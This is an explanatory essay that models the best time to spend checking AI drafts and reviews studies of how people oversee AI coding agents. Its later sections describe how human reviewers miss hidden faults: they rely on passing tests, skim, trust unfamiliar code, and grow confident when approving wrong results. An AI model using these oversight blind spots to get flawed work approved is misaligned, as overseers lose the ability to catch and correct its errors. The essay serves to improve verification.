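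t + qR + q(c − R) exp(−t/k)

A longer check increases the first term and reduces the last. Another minute is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected later cost. The saving per minute is (q(c − R)/k) exp(−t/k), and setting this equal to 1 gives the best checking time:

t = k ln(q/q*), where q* = k/(c − R)

If q is below q*, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves, so the best checking time is zero. Suppose k is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Then q* is 5/590, or 0.85%.

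| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 25% to 1%, the checker saves 16 minutes per draft but lets through as many errors as before. This is because she stops checking when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute, and that level of risk doesn't depend on how good the AI is. Making errors easier to find, for example by adding sources or tests, lowers k and reduces the number that get through.

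A checker can lose a lot of time by trusting the AI too much. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error but she believes that only 1% do. She checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of her drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. She appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, including repairs she no longer makes, but she loses 33.5 minutes once the later consequences of the missed errors are included. If she instead believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is, she loses only 7 minutes. A checker who is unsure of the error rate should therefore assume a fairly high one.

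Lijo tested the prediction about trust on an AI reviewer, which checked AI-written briefs against companies' financial filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It then missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. As the stated error rate rose, the reviewer switched abruptly from checking little to checking almost everything, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase. Because the reviewer was an AI, the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

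The formula assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters and that a repaired draft is sound. It also assumes that the checker knows q, k and the costs, decides on her checking time in advance, and tries to minimise the total cost, including costs that fall on others. She never rejects a sound draft. When the checker is not an expert, the most doubtful assumption is that she would find any error if she looked for long enough.

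A small change to the formula shows why this last assumption matters. If the checker can recognise only half of all errors, her best checking time falls from 12.3 to 8.9 minutes when q is 10%, because she can't find the other half however long she looks. Nearly 6% of drafts still contain an error after she checks them. In this case, a better AI does make the finished work more accurate, because the checker can't make up for the errors she doesn't recognise.

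The same reasoning can divide a fixed number of hours among many items. Koopman's rule is to search only the items that are likely enough to contain an error, and to search each until they all have the same remaining chance of a hidden error. In Jain and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong on 39.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences and about 7.6% of the rest. Suppose checkers have an average of 3 minutes per sentence and k is 5 minutes. If they divided their time equally, they would find 106 of the AI's 236 errors. If they spent 10 minutes on each doubtful sentence and 1.8 on each of the others, they would find 134 in the same number of hours. If they also reject true sentences, as the study's raters did, it may be even better for them to check only the doubtful sentences and leave the rest to the AI.

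### How people decide when to check

People say they adjust their checking in roughly the way the formula recommends. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or the AI had done well before. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 39% of people said high stakes prompted them to double-check a chatbot.

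Surveys are a poor guide to how often people check. In that survey, 14 people said they always verified chatbot answers and 39 said they never did, but in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% said they always verify factual content. People may have understood the two questions differently, and neither study's figures come from watching people work.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use AI agents to write code, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. One developer read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The developers seldom watched an agent while it worked. Reviewing its code afterwards was slow because they hadn't written it, and each time the agent fixed a problem, they felt they had to review everything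 again.

The developers therefore took shortcuts. They judged the agent's plan instead of its code, relied on passing tests, or skimmed the result for anything odd. When they didn't know the programming language or library, some simply trusted the agent. Errors are hardest to find in unfamiliar code, so under the formula a short check may be sensible if a mistake would do little harm. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, which is reasonable only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

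Past success is a weaker reason to stop checking than it seems. According to Lijo, a checker would need 352 drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. She would also have to check each draft well enough to be sure it had no errors. In practice, she counts a draft as a success whenever she fails to notice its error. If she notices 40% of errors, she will estimate the AI's error rate at 40% of its true value, and she will then check less and notice even fewer errors.

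Dissanayake and colleagues also watched 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. People fixed these hidden faults in 28 of 71 tasks. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the code, and people chose when to stop, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have exposed the missed faults.

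The quality of the checks mattered as well as the time spent on them. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did some checking beyond the required tests, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks, their checks produced evidence of the fault, but in 5 of those they didn't realise what it meant. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix the fault, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

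A clearer display of the agent's work may not solve this problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display made people more confident but hardly more accurate. Their confidence rose most when they approved a wrong result.

Obvious failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the real difference may be much smaller. If the effect is real, developers could regularly mix known faults into reviewers' work and tell them afterwards what they missed. A similar approach, using bursts of targets with feedback, helped people who were searching images for rare targets.
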